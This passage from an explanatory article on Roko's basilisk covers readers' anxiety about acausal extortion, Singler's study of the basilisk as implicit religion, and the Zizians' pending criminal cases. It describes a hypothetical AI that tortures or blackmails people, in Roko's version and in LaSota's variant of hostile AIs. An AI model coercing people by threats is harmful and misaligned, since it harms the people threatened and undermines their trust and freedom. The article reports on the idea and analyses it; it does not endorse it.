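One commenter objected that making "moving on" the goal already means not taking the question seriously. The commenter said that changing how someone feels isn't an argument, and expected the people Raemon had in mind to be indignant about it. Raemon partly accepted this and rewrote the opening to explain more and persuade less. But Raemon also thinks that the fear that AI will kill everyone, which people should take in properly and then act on, probably looks just as bewildering to a newcomer. This makes it hard for people to know which kind of fear they have.

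The commenter's own, more practical suggestion was that there are many important questions you can't make progress on, and you can reasonably put one aside when you can't find out more with the effort you have available. This gives a worried person a reason to stop without pretending that philosophers have settled the matter.

Another reader of Raemon's post had been thinking about acausal extortion for around ten months and felt stuck. This reader mainly feared having already thought about it in too much detail, which Yudkowsky had warned against in 2010. His warning might help someone who hasn't started, but someone who has can only go back over their thoughts to check whether they went too far, which means thinking about the blackmailer again. Raemon tells such people, "You cannot actually hurt yourself in this way," after explaining why. With the explanation, this seems much better advice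 for them than the warning, but the reader had seen it and was still anxious.

### The basilisk as religion

RationalWiki's article suggests replacing "artificial intelligence" with "God" and "acausal trade" with "prayer" while reading. The anthropologist Beth Singler makes a more careful comparison in *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, published in 2018 in the journal *Implicit Religion*. "Implicit religion" is a term for commitments that take a religious form among people who may not think of them as religious.

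Singler studies the thought experiment and the uproar and anxiety it provoked in the community where Roko posted it. She considers how it draws on older religious arguments, such as Pascal's, and concludes that the community's expectations of the "Singularity", meaning here a superintelligent AI with purposes of its own, can be an example of implicit religion.

Someone could reject every step of Roko's argument and still expect an all-powerful being to arrive and either save everyone or destroy them. The basilisk's resemblance to the doctrine of hell doesn't make the argument wrong, but it may help explain why the basilisk upsets people who think it's nonsense. One LessWrong user had a milder reaction of the same kind to the description of hell in James Joyce's *A Portrait of the Artist as a Young Man*. He had always thought the probability of hell was ludicrously tiny, but it felt higher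 after he read the novel.

### Ziz LaSota and the Zizians

The most serious harm connected with the basilisk involves a small group that outsiders call the Zizians, after Jack "Ziz" LaSota. AP's *Competency review ordered for leader of cultlike Zizians group* (2026) links the group to six deaths since 2022. One member died during an attack on a landlord in California, and the landlord was later killed. The parents of another member, Michelle Zajko, were shot dead in Pennsylvania. In January 2025, a border agent and a group member died in a shootout in Vermont. Authorities describe LaSota as the group's apparent leader. Her lawyers say she rejects the name "Zizian" and denies that she and her friends formed a cult.

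In 2025, *The New York Times* reported that LaSota had been preoccupied with Roko's basilisk. It quoted her blog, where she wrote that she had come to expect all the unfriendly AIs to join forces to torture her "until the end of the universe" if she kept trying to save the world.

This is nearly the reverse of what Roko described. His AI was benevolent and punished people for doing too little to prevent a catastrophe, whereas LaSota expected hostile AIs to punish her for trying to prevent one. Giving in to the threat she expected would therefore mean abandoning that work. Yudkowsky had worried in 2010 that people would come up with variants of the basilisk. LaSota's variant shows that one can frighten the person who thinks of it whether or not any AI would act on it.

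Nobody seems to have shown that this fear led to any of the deaths. AP reports that members appear to hold radical beliefs about veganism, animal rights, gender identity and AI, but that doesn't show that their beliefs about AI motivated a killing.

Much of what happened is also still in dispute. In February 2026, according to The Independent's *A year after border agent's killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges*, seven members were in jail in three states and none of their cases had gone to trial. Several have moved since then:

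- **LaSota** faces a federal gun charge in Maryland, as well as state charges there. Prosecutors have also accused her of obstructing the investigation into the deaths of Zajko's parents. In March 2026 a judge ordered a review of whether she was mentally competent to stand trial. In November she was preparing to represent herself in the federal case, as Fenton (2026), in *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution*, reported. Moise (2026), in *Jack „Ziz” LaSota susține că este abuzat în închisoare*, adds that she pleads not guilty and that nobody has charged her with any of the killings.
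- **Zajko** faces two counts of first-degree murder over her parents' deaths, according to Keays (2026), in *Zizian member tied to border patrol agent killing in Vermont now charged*. A Pennsylvania prosecutor announced the charges in June.
- **Teresa Youngblut** has pleaded not guilty to murdering the border agent, David Maland, and could face the death penalty. Officials had said that agents stopped her car because a database wrongly listed her companion's visa as expired. Her lawyers say the agents already knew that the visa was valid, as NEPM's *New court filing raises questions about lead-up to fatal shooting* (2026) explains. In September her case had its first hearing in more than a year, which Keays (2026), in *'If you can't do it, I'll do it'*, covered.

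Anna Salamon, who directs the Center for Applied Rationality, blames a broader idea than the basilisk, the view that AI will either bring utopia or kill everybody. In a remark that the *Times* also printed, she said this view was already partway to the dynamics of a doomsday cult. Most people who hold it have never hurt anyone, so it can't be the whole explanation either.

In the 2016 survey, about a fifth of respondents already thought that ideas like the basilisk were dangerous for social reasons, and the form gave the example of a cult using them. The passage from LaSota's blog fits that example only loosely, because it describes what she herself feared, not a threat she used on anyone else.
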